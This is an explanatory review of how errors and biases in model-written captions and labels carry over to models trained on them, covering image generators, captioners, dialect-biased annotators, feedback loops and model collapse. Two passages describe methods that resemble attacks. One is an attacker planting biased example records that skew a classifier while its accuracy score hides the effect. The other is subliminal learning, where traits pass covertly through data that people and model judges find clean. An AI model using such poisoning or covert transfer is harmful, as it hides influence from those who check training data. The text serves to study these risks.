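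The decline may have been gentler for several reasons. PixArt-α had already learned from many other images, and the altered sentences were usually still mostly true. The tests also checked only whether an image had the right features, so an object could be in a slightly different place without lowering the score. In photographs, unlike the letter videos, attributes are also correlated. If a caption calls a banana blue, thousands of other captions and pictures contradict it, whereas a moving R is no more likely to be red than green.

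*Moving Alphabet* is therefore good evidence that caption errors can do disproportionate damage, but a poor guide to what error rate causes it in real datasets. It also tested only random errors. A captioner that always invents a name for the same kind of plant, as DALL-E 3's did, teaches the generator a false meaning rather than mixing many wrong images into the range for a caption. Guidance would make the generator follow that false meaning more closely.

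Cheng and colleagues then compared captions by three models on 118,000 photographs. Captions by uform, a small captioning model, mentioned 6.5 things on average and were 83% accurate, while those by BLIP-2 mentioned 2.1 and were 93% accurate. Two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion did slightly better with BLIP-2's captions than with uform's, and best with LLaVA's, which mentioned 4.9 things and were 91% accurate. But LLaVA also judged the accuracy of all three sets, including its own.

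### Why faulty synthetic captions can still be an improvement

The original captions that synthetic ones replace also contain errors. *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, a draft from December 2024, compared original and synthetic captions for 400,000 web images. LLaVA-1.6 and Share-Captioner wrote the synthetic captions, and GPT-4o checked how many of the objects named in the captions of 1,000 images were missing from the images. The researchers then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on each set of captions and gave it 800 prompts about positions, colours, quantities and features such as open or closed eyes. GPT-4o also judged whether each generated image matched its prompt.

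| Captions | Average words | Objects per caption | Absent objects | Prompts followed | Prompts followed, suspect words given less weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 10 | 2.1 | 18.8% | 36.5% | – |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 118 | 6.5 | 17.0% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Share-Captioner | 154 | 6.5 | 19.7% | 41.5% | 43.0% |

The captions with the highest hallucination rate produced the generator that followed prompts best. The two captioners and the original text had similar hallucination rates, but both captioners correctly named more than five objects per image, while the original text named fewer than two. The captioners also invented about three times as many objects as the original text, but the generator evidently gained more from the additional true statements than it lost through the false ones.

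Synthetic captions may also have an advantage in style. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) suggests that they help partly because they contain more text per image and partly because they resemble the prompts the generator receives later. This resemblance could have affected the comparison in the draft, because one of its test prompts, "The image shows four individuals posing for a photograph", is typical of how captioning models write.

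A caption's length can also help or hurt a generator, regardless of the caption's accuracy. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran more than 300 controlled experiments for *i1* and found that generators trained on long captions were stronger overall but did worse on short prompts, unless a language model expanded the prompts first. Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand prompts for DALL-E 3 for the same reason. The *i1* experiments also confirmed that the choice of captioner still makes an important difference to the generator.

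The last column of the table shows the results of an attempt to reduce the harm from hallucinations. Hallucinated words are often predictable from the preceding text, so the researchers had LLaVA calculate how likely each word was without the image. If the likelihood was above a threshold, they reduced the word's influence on the generator during training. With this change, the share of prompts the generator followed rose by 1.5 percentage points for both sets of captions.

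That gain is too small to be convincing. With 800 prompts, each average has a sampling error of about 1.7 points. With LLaVA's captions, the method also made the images less realistic by a standard measure and lowered accuracy on quantities from 21% to 12%. Only one of five thresholds gave the reported 43.0%, and the others gave between 33.3% and 40.0%. The draft attributes these five results to LLaVA's captions, but the best one matches the draft's result for Share-Captioner in every number. The draft also has placeholders where the number of captions and the name of a third captioner should be. The comparison between original and synthetic captions is more credible, because Betker and colleagues found a similar result with generators trained from scratch. Their generators' images matched even the original web captions slightly better after training on synthetic ones.

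### When a few wrong captions help

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, found that a small number of wrong captions can improve a generator. They trained over 50 models on ImageNet, where each image has one of 1,000 class labels, and CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. In most experiments, they corrupted between 2.5% and 20% of the data by replacing labels with random ones or swapping the captions of two images. In others, they had GPT-4 rewrite captions to include errors.

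The main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones and is lower when the two sets are more alike. FID fell from 10.1 to 9.0 when 2.5% of ImageNet labels were wrong. Image quality and diversity generally improved when up to about 7.5% of labels or captions were wrong, and declined as the share rose further. GPT-4's errors had a similar effect to swapped captions.

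The benefit probably doesn't come from the false information itself. Chen and colleagues also tried other ways of making the labels less exact:

| Change to the ImageNet training | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 9.44 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of the label's embedding) | 8.67 |
| Label smoothing (blending each label slightly with the others) | 8.49 |
| Some labels wrong | 8.44 |
| Random noise added to every label's embedding | 6.91–7.00 |

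All of these make the model less likely to tie each label too closely to the particular images it trained on. Adding noise worked best, and it doesn't involve mislabelling any images.

They support this with a theory for a simplified case in which the images of each class form a bell-shaped cloud of points. Let $\hat\mu$ and $\Sigma$ be the centre and spread of the training images in a class, and $\gamma$ the amount of noise in its label. The generated images then have

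$$\text{centre}=\frac{\hat\mu}{1+\gamma^2},\qquad \text{spread}=\Sigma+\frac{\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,\|\hat\mu\|^2 I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the spread grows equally in every direction. Without noise, the model reproduces the spread of its training images, which tends to be slightly smaller than that of all possible images of the class. A little noise corrects this, but more noise pulls the centre away from where it should be. In the theory, the helpful amount shrinks as the number of images per class grows, in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If real generators behave in the same way, wrong captions should help less in very large datasets.

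These results seem to contradict *Moving Alphabet*, which found severe damage with 5% of attributes wrong. They differ partly because the studies measured different things. FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its caption, so a good picture of a dog can improve the score even if the prompt asked for a cat. For the models trained on CC3M, Chen and colleagues also used CLIP to measure how well images matched their captions, and slight corruption improved that score too. But CLIP compares only the general content of image and text and can easily miss a wrong number or position. Zheng and colleagues compared every generated video with the one correct version, so any additional variety counted as an error.

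Guidance may also explain some of it. Chen and colleagues generated their images with guidance scales from 1.5 to 10, which should remove many of the wrong images that random caption errors cause, while the main results in *Moving Alphabet* don't use guidance.

The two studies also counted errors differently. Swapping 5% of image-caption pairs leaves the other 95% of captions untouched, but making 5% of the attributes wrong in the letter videos' captions puts an error in about half of them. At the 1% level, where Zheng and colleagues found no harm, about 13% of captions contained an error. The mistakes of real captioners are more like those in the letter videos, with one or two false details in an otherwise true description. In the tests by Saito and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 0.3 wrong sentences per caption, so at most 30% of its captions contained an error. That limit is between the 13%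 at which the letter generators were unharmed and the level at which their error had almost quadrupled.

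## Are social biases inherited, and do they grow?

Student models often inherit social biases from their labellers. In some experiments the biases were stronger in the student than in its training data, and in others they were weaker.

Bias inheritance means that a labeller's social bias passes to a student through the data. Bias amplification means that the bias is stronger in the student's outputs than in its training data. Suppose a labeller describes 70% of the doctors in a set of blurred photographs as men, although only half are. A student that also describes 70% as men has inherited the bias, and one that describes 90% as men has amplified it.

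Social biases are systematic errors tied to features such as a woman's name or a dialect, so adding more data of the same kind doesn't average them out.

### Why a bias can grow or disappear

If a student finds no further pattern in the captions of the blurred photographs, it learns that "man" has a probability of 70%. If it always writes the most probable word, it will then describe every doctor as a man, which amplifies the bias. A student that samples words in proportion to their probabilities will write "man" 70% of the time, so it inherits the bias without amplifying it.

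A student model that chooses the most probable answer can also remove a bias, just as it removes scattered labelling mistakes. If a labeller wrongly marks 10% of harmless messages in standard English as toxic and 20% of those in a minority dialect, an ideal student would mark none of them toxic. The bias survives if the wrong labels all fall on messages with a particular word or phrase.

### Measuring gender bias in captions

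Researchers commonly use three measures. Gender error is the share of captions that call a woman a man or a man a woman.

Recall disparity measures whether captions mention the same objects equally often for both sexes:

$$\text{disparity}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\text{recall}_{\text{man},j}-\text{recall}_{\text{woman},j}\right|$$

Here $m$ is the number of kinds of object, and $\text{recall}_{\text{man},j}$ is how often captions mention object $j$ when it appears in a picture of a man. If captions mention 60% of the handbags in pictures of men and 40% of those in pictures of women, handbags contribute a difference of 20 points. The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so chance differences don't cancel out and even an unbiased captioner will score above zero.

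LIC, short for leakage in captioning, measures how easily a classifier can guess a person's sex from the rest of the caption. Researchers blank out words such as "woman" and "he", train the classifier on the remaining text, and calculate

$$\text{leakage}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\,r_i,\qquad \text{LIC}=\text{leakage}_{\text{model}}-\text{leakage}_{\text{human}}$$

where $h_i$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct sex for caption $i$, and $r_i$ is 1 if it guesses correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose it guesses correctly for three of four captions, with confidences of 90%, 80% and 70%. The leakage is then 2.4/4, or 60%. If the leakage for human captions of the same pictures is 45%, LIC is 15.

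A high LIC doesn't necessarily indicate stereotyping. A caption that correctly mentions a beard or a dress also helps the classifier, and longer captions mention more such details.

### Training on richer captions

*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) used these measures to compare COCO's human captions with three more detailed sets for the same images. One set was made with the ShareGPT4V method. ChatGPT produced the other two by combining the human captions with the output of several vision models (FuseCap) or with captions by BLIP (CapsFusion). The researchers then fine-tuned a BLIP captioner on each of the four sets and had it caption new images.

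Each cell in the table gives the score of the training captions, then the score of the student's captions. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Training captions | Objects mentioned | Gender error | LIC | Recall disparity | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 42.6 → 45.7 | 0 → 3.1 | 0 → 5.5 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0 → 4.7 |
| CapsFusion | 44.6 → 48.0 | 1.4 → 4.2 | 1.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 8.8 | 3.5 → 7.2 |
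| FuseCap | 59.4 → 56.9 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.9 → 16.3 | 9.2 → 13.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | 61.7 → 56.3 | 2.5 → 3.4 | 17.4 → 14.3 | 24.9 → 30.5 | 20.7 → 21.5 |

This is good evidence of inheritance. The two caption sets with high LIC produced the two student models with high LIC, and the students' hallucination and recall disparity closely followed those of their training captions.

The evidence of amplification is much weaker. Hirota and colleagues state that models trained on the richer captions amplified gender bias by an average of 30.9% and increased hallucination by 59.5%. The 59.5% matches the average relative rise in CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. Much of that rise comes from CapsFusion, where the share doubled, but only from 2.2% to 4.4%. The 30.9% is harder to reconstruct, because averaging the relative changes in the nine gender figures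 for the richer sets gives about 91%, while adding up the figures before comparing them gives about 29%.

A bigger problem is that the student trained on human captions also became worse. Its gender error, LIC and hallucination rate rose by more percentage points than those of any student trained on richer captions, so on these measures the experiment doesn't show that model-written captions cause more amplification than human ones. Much of the rise may come from BLIP's own mistakes.

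The zeros for human captions also make the richer sets look worse by comparison. LIC subtracts the leakage of human captions, so human captions must score zero. CHAIR counts an object as present if a human caption mentions it, so human captions can't hallucinate by that measure. Gender error is presumably zero because the sex labels agree with the human captions. A percentage rise from zero is undefined, so the headline figures can't include the student trained on human captions.

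For ShareGPT4V, LIC fell from 17.4 in the training captions to 14.3 in the student's captions, so the student inherited most of the leakage but did not amplify it. The student also mentioned fewer objects than its training captions did, which may explain the fall. Across the four training sets, LIC rose almost exactly in line with the share of objects mentioned. Four sets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that LIC partly measures how much detail captions contain.

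The best evidence of amplification is recall disparity, which rose by 5.6 points for ShareGPT4V and 6.4 for FuseCap, but only 0.8 for human captions. Some of this difference could still be due to chance, because the student captioned different images from those in its training set. The disparities didn't always follow stereotypes. ShareGPT4V captions mentioned handbags much more often in pictures of men, while human captions showed almost no difference.

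### Does the student guess the object or the person?

A captioner that writes "a woman is holding a knife" too often may be reporting knives too often in pictures of women, or women too often in pictures of knives. LIC can't distinguish between these errors. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (Nair, Tokas and Kerner, 2025) introduces a measure that can, called DBAC, and applies it to 13 captioners.

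All 13 models associated objects with a person's sex less strongly than human captions did. But eight were more biased than human captions when inferring a person's sex from the objects. BLIP was among the eight, so this bias could have affected all four student models in the previous experiment.

Nair and colleagues also covered up the people in the pictures step by step, which forced BLIP to rely more on the surroundings. DBAC rose from 10 to 33, as it should. LIC fell from 11.3 to 9.0, rose to 10.8 and then fell to 0.1. LIC also varied considerably with the language model inside the classifier. A three-point change in LIC, like the one for ShareGPT4V, is therefore weak evidence on its own.

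### Generated pictures with existing captions

A model can also generate a dataset's images instead of its captions. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues replaced 20% to 100% of the images in COCO and CC3M with Stable Diffusion images generated from the original captions. They then used COCO to train captioning models and CC3M to train a version of CLIP.

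Increasing the share of generated images did not consistently amplify bias. In CLIP's image search, the gap between men and women narrowed, the gap between age groups widened, and the gap between skin tones stayed the same. About half the CLIP results showed no clear trend. For one captioner, ClipCap, the skin-tone score on LIC, a measure of bias in captions, rose from 1.1 to 3.1, but for another it was 2.2 whether the images were all real or all generated.

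The researchers suggest two reasons. First, the original datasets were already very unbalanced, so replacing their images with similarly biased ones might change little. In the CC3M images they checked, there were about ten times as many people with lighter skin as with darker skin. Second, Stable Diffusion blurred many faces, which would have made it harder for the student models to learn about sex or age. Newer generators draw clearer faces, so blurring may no longer limit the bias.

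Generated images can reduce bias if researchers design them for that purpose. *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) used a model to paint generated men and women over the people in real photographs, so that both sexes appeared equally often in the same surroundings. The model made 30 versions of each photograph for each sex, and filters selected the one that best preserved the original objects and colours and matched the prompt.

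| Captioner | LIC, real images | LIC, real and generated images | LIC, only generated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClipCap | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Transformer | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Caption quality hardly changed. Mixing in the real images may have helped less because the generated people in the mix were disproportionately of the sex that was rarer in each setting. A student model that can distinguish generated people from real ones could use that difference to predict a person's sex.

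### Names and dialects in text labels

Text labels had social biases long before language models wrote them. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that human annotators' toxicity labels correlated with features of African American English. Classifiers trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect.

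Current language models have similar biases. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, collected over four million judgements from 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick. In one experiment, he changed only the first name in short biographies. In another, he presented the same content in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. The dialect had much larger effects:

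| Judgement | Change in "yes" answers for the dialect version | Models that changed in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −31 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −18 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 points | 18 of 19 |

The effects of names were mostly a few points or less. For example, 18 of the 19 models more often judged people with Black names to be aggressive, but the average difference was 1.2 points, and it was statistically significant for only one model. The gap for self-discipline was larger, at 6 points. All 19 models judged people with Black or Arab names to be more hireable than people with White names. Törnberg suspects that developers overcorrected a well-known form of discrimination while leaving less visible ones in place.

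The dialect results come from only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed by applying documented features of the dialect. Törnberg also made no comparison with human annotators, some of whom might also call a text with "ain't" unprofessional. This objection is weaker for toxicity and anger, because the two texts in each pair had the same meaning.

Törnberg didn't train a student on these labels, but the size of the gaps gives some idea of what would happen. For the average gap in professional tone to be 77 points, models must have called at least 77% of the standard texts professional and at most 23% of the dialect ones. An ideal student that always gives the most common label for each kind of text would call all the standard texts professional and none of the dialect ones, widening the gap to 100 points. The 9-point gap in toxicity could disappear in the student, or survive if the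 labellers reacted to particular expressions.

Dialect bias can also enter training through models that write or score text. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on African American Language than on mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models favored standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in the dialect. If such models write a training set, the dialect will probably be rare in it, even if the models respond politely to its speakers.

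### When a model learns from its own biased text

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write texts with deliberate gender or cultural biases, then fine-tuned the same model on a mixture of these texts and real data. Biased texts made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the training set.

The biases were of six types. A contextual bias came from background information in the prompt, and a contrastive one from a direct comparison between groups. In either case, the prompt could name one group characteristic, name a combination of several, or merely hint at them through a person's name. The researchers tested the students on ten tasks, with these main results:

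| Task | Effect of biased training text |
|---|---|
| Identifying a profession from a biography | More accurate for men, less accurate for women |
| Recommending a salary | Higher for both sexes, but the rise was larger for men |
| Recommending candidates | More Spanish candidates, especially men, and fewer Arabic ones |
| Detecting misogyny or homophobia | Less accurate, especially with more biased text |
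| Less closely related tasks, such as detecting hate speech | More accurate with 10% or 20% biased text |
| Writing stories | Fewer negative adjectives for Spanish culture, more for Arabic culture at 20% and 50% |

Explicit contrastive and implicit contextual biases generally did the most harm. The training set stayed the same size, so the biased texts replaced real ones, and some of the losses may come from the poorer quality of generated text. But poor quality alone doesn't easily explain why accuracy rose for men and fell for women.

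Biographies that the model wrote from a "neutral" prompt, which didn't ask for bias or mention sex, led to the largest disparities in hiring. The model had written more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect, so a shortage of women in the generated data can't by itself explain the harm to women.

The effect reversed in a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini. Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with biased ones, and the fine-tuned model then recommended higher salaries for women, lower salaries for men, and more women for jobs. They suggest that earlier training for fairness had made the model sensitive to gender bias, so biased examples triggered a correction. They didn't test this explanation, though it would fit Törnberg's finding on names and hiring.

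With Llama, the disparities grew when the researchers repeated the process for several rounds. For image classifiers, however, *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations* (2024) found that the outcome depended on the dataset, the classifier and the generator.

Li and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the harm:

- They put a warning that the text might contain bias in front of each biased text. This worked best for gender bias and for simple classification tasks.
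- They replaced words for groups, such as "Arabic", with a blank. This worked best when only 5% of the data was biased and the bias was explicit.
- They added a penalty to the training for differences between generated and real text. This worked best for classification and other coarse decisions, and with small shares of biased text.

None of them worked reliably across tasks. Blanking out group words has an obvious limit, because a classifier can often guess a person's sex from a caption after the same treatment. The penalty has a less obvious one:

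$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\left(\mathbb E_{\text{real}}[\phi(x,y)]-\mathbb E_{\text{generated}}[\phi(x,y)]\right)^2$$

$\phi(x,y)$ is the embedding of a question $x$ and its answer $y$. The formula compares only the average embeddings of the two sets. If generated texts exaggerate male and female stereotypes in opposite directions, the averages can match even when the individual texts are heavily stereotyped.

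### Biased examples in generated tables

Hospitals and banks often have too few records to train a classifier, so researchers have had language models generate more. The model receives a few dozen real records in its prompt and writes new ones in the same style. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the records in the prompt are biased, using four open models with up to 70 billion parameters and generating 5,000 records for each setting.

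The models reproduced the bias roughly in proportion. When a larger share of the people in the example records were Black, a larger share of the people in the generated records were too. The output followed the examples more closely when the prompt contained more of them. The models also copied associations. When women in the examples had high incomes unusually often, the generated women had high incomes more often too, while the figures for men hardly changed.

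Recasens and colleagues then simulated an attacker who contributes some of 80 example records. They measured the effect by the statistical parity difference:

$$\text{SPD}=P(\text{favourable outcome}\mid\text{group})-P(\text{favourable outcome}\mid\text{others})$$

One dataset, Compas, contains records of defendants and is used to predict whether they will reoffend. The attacker's records described African-American defendants who reoffended but otherwise looked ordinary. Mistral-7B generated new records from a mix of these and other records, and a classifier trained on the new records made predictions about real defendants.

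| Planted examples | Gap between groups in the generated records | Gap in the classifier's predictions | Classifier's F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 points | 5 points | 0.52 |
| 30% | 38 points | 27 points | 0.49 |
| 60% | 43 points | 35 points | 0.55 |

The classifier became much less fair, but its F1 score barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed this. Hiding the defendants' race from the classifier reduced the effect but did not remove it, because other details in the records were correlated with race.

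The model also added bias of its own, even when none of its examples were planted. In that case, Qwen-70B generated Compas records with a gap of 51 points. A classifier trained on them had a gap of 34 points, compared with 13 for one trained on real records. On a diabetes dataset, by contrast, the planted examples reduced an existing gap between age groups.

The figures for individual classifiers may be unreliable, because the study gives two very different gaps, 12 points in one table and 52 in another, for what appears to be the same case: a random forest trained on clean Compas records from Granite-8B. Planted examples increase the gap in the first table but reduce it in the second. There is much stronger evidence that the generated records copy biased examples than there is for the exact effect on classifiers.

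### Can a trait pass through data that look clean?

In all these cases, a careful reader could in principle find the bias in the data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that have nothing to do with it. *Nature* published their study in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

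1. Researchers instruct the labeller to love cats, for example, and then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often becomes far more likely to name cats. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for a few animals with the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Their labeller and student came from the same base model, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is still most consistent under this condition.

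Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, explain why a shared base model matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights of the base model. Fine-tuning a labeller to have some trait moves them to $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ its size. The student also starts at $\theta_0$, and training on the labeller's numbers changes its weights by $\delta$. Its squared distance from the labeller then changes by

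$$\|\delta\|^2-2\varepsilon\,\delta^{\top}\Delta$$

If $\delta$ points even slightly in the direction of $\Delta$, a small enough step makes this negative, so the student moves closer to the labeller. Weights that affect the choice of numbers also affect other answers, so the student may also acquire the trait. The same change to the weights would have a different effect in a model with a different origin.

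$\delta$ and $\Delta$ are plausibly aligned, because training makes the student's numbers resemble those of a labeller that differs from the student only by $\varepsilon\Delta$, but the formula doesn't prove it. The explanation fits less well when the labeller has the trait only because of an instruction in its prompt, since its weights haven't changed.

Hatami and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in models that process images. They fine-tuned one labeller to choose pictures of a particular animal, and a control labeller to choose that animal only half the time. Both labellers then counted geometric shapes and generated numbers from a range that depended on the count. The two students received the same images and prompts but learned from different numbers. The biased labeller's student chose the target animal more often, by up to about 10 percentage points. Preferences for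 facial features such as beards or headwear also passed to students, and so did some of the labeller's wording.

### How general is subliminal learning?

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile and depends on a particular training method. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights $W_0$ unchanged and trains a small addition:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how complex the addition $BA$ can be, and $\alpha$ controls its strength. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving labeller mentioned wolves. Before fine-tuning, they did so 8.9% of the time.

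| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same system prompt in training and test | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 22.0% |
| No system prompt in test | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 10.7% |

The effect was strongest at a medium rank, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. Switching off the addition only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues suggest that at certain ranks the addition can't reproduce the labeller's number patterns without also changing unrelated preferences.

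This is strong evidence that subliminal learning isn't an inevitable result of training on a model's output. The effect could still cause harm, because LoRA is common and developers often use the same system prompt in training and deployment. The results for the GPT models also remain unexplained, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A student may also acquire a related trait instead of the labeller's own. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave labellers one of 30 favourite colours, animals or cities and measured how the probability of every possible answer changed in the student:

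$$\text{SL}(z,z')=\text{average of }\log\frac{\text{probability of answer }z'\text{ after training}}{\text{probability of answer }z'\text{ before training}}$$

Here $z$ is the labeller's trait. The labeller's own trait gained more probability than any other answer in nearly 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance among 30 possible answers. In the other 75.3%, a different answer gained more, often one from the same group, such as shades of red. For example, a labeller that loved emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by more than that of "emerald". A test for the labeller's exact trait could therefore miss a real change in the student.

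Zhao and Zhong found related traits rising together in Llama 3.1, whereas Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in that model. The difference may come from how they measured the effect, because the probability of an answer can rise a lot before a model gives that answer. But Zhao and Zhong trained every student with rank-8 LoRA, so their results can't rebut the objection that the effect depends on LoRA.

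None of these experiments transmitted a racial or gender bias through numbers. The closest result was a preference for certain faces in the study by Hatami and colleagues. For ordinary captions and labels, biases visible in the text are a more immediate concern.

Other 2026 studies suggest that hidden transmission isn't limited to number lists or closely related models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) groups several such effects under the name covert influence, where a student acquires a bias from data in which neither people nor a model used as a judge can find much trace of it. One of these, phantom transfer, can occur between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. In another, logit-linear selection, the labeller scores existing examples instead of writing new ones, and researchers keep those that best fit the preference it was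 told to have. A model that only filters a dataset might therefore also pass on a trait, even if people wrote every sentence in it.

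## What happens when each model labels data for the next?

A model can label the data that trains its successor, which then labels data for its own successor, and so on. Each round of this loop has the same steps:

1. Developers train a model on the current dataset.
2. The model labels new items, such as photographs without captions.
3. Developers add these labels to the dataset, or replace older data with them.
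4. They train the next model on the result.

A small error or bias in the labels can grow large if each model adds to it. Whether this happens depends mainly on how much each model adds and how much human-labelled data the training data includes.

### A bias in numbers

Suppose half the doctors in a collection of photographs are men, and people caption them correctly. Let $b_t$ be the number of percentage points by which the $t$-th model overstates the share of men. In each round, a fraction $h$ of the training captions comes from people and the rest from the previous model, so the training captions overstate the share by $(1-h)\,b_{t-1}$. If every model adds a drift of $d$ points to the bias in its training data, then

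$$b_t=(1-h)\,b_{t-1}+d$$

The bias stops changing when it reaches $d/h$. The table shows how it develops in five cases.

| Human captions in each round | Drift per round | 1st model | 5th model | 10th model | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50, so every doctor is a man |
| 20% | 2 points | 2 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 points | 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 20% | None | 10 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 0 |
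| None | None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The drift might also depend on the existing bias. If each model exaggerates the bias in its training data by a quarter, then $b_t=1.25\,(1-h)\,b_{t-1}$. The bias grows if people write less than 20% of the captions and shrinks if they write more.

### Sampling or giving the top answer

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a loop in which nobody deletes old data. In each round, the dataset gains $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ with labels from the latest model. If a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than $\delta$ on average, and $\delta$ doesn't rise as the dataset grows, they prove that

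$$\text{bias relative to human labels}\le\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

This is the same limit as $d/h$, because $m/(m+k)$ is the human share of the new labels. Keeping the old data makes the bias approach the limit more slowly.

The drift depends on how the model chooses its answers. As with the blurred photographs of doctors, always giving the most likely answer exaggerates a majority, while sampling preserves it. In an example from Taori and Hashimoto, two thirds of a set of indistinguishable pictures of female health workers are labelled "nurse". A model that always gives the most likely answer will label all of them "nurse", a drift of 33 points in one round, while sampling produces no drift.

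They tested the loop on three tasks. In the first, a classifier sorted small images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. The classifier always gave its top answer, but when networks that fit their training labels perfectly can't tell two classes apart, their answers across many similar images often roughly match the proportions in the labels. Because the dataset had grown tenfold, accuracy also rose by 1.6 points, which shows that a model can become more accurate and more biased in the same loop.

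The second task was to identify activities and the people doing them. For activities such as cooking, where about 70% of the human labels were female, the first model answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds the share was 97%, or 95% when people supplied half the new labels. For activities with mostly male labels, the answers drifted toward "male". Most of the bias therefore appeared in the first round, and extra human labels made little difference. The first model had drifted 20 points from the human labels, so even with 50% human labels the limit on drift is 40 points, more than the 30 points possible between 70% and 100%.

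In the third task, GPT-2 completed sentences for 13 rounds, again supplying 80% of the new data. One version sampled its words and another used beam search, which looks for the most probable sequence. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. The average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, exceeding the theoretical limit. The share of toxic completions stayed at 14.5% with sampling but fell to 11.5% with beam search, so favouring the most probable text can also make an undesirable trait rarer.

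### How rare things disappear

A loop can lose information even if the labeller samples without drift. Suppose one caption in 1,000 mentions a heron. If a model generates 1,000 captions at the correct rate, the probability that none mentions a heron is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. In that case, a successor that learns only from those captions cannot learn to mention herons.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare events. By late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They prove that if each generation copies the proportions in a finite sample from the last one, a single category eventually takes over, and each category's chance of doing so equals its original share. A loop that starts with 70% male doctors therefore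 has a 70% chance of ending with only men. The average share of men across many such loops stays at 70%, although each loop eventually has all men or none. With common categories, a takeover needs roughly as many generations as there are items in each sample, so the loss of rare categories matters much sooner.

They also fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model wrote a continuation for each passage, the next model trained on those continuations, and this repeated for nine generations. Perplexity on real text started at about 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points. When they included a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly. They generated the text with beam search, which drifted much faster than sampling in the experiments with GPT-2, so sampling might have done less damage.

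### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that in most such experiments new data replaces old data, whereas on the web it accumulates. They trained small language models on children's stories, had them write new stories, and trained the next models on either the new stories alone or the old and new together. Over the rounds, the error on test stories rose for every model when the old stories were replaced, but stayed the same or fell when they were kept. Enlarging the dataset without keeping the original stories only slowed the rise in error, so the benefit didn't come from size alone.

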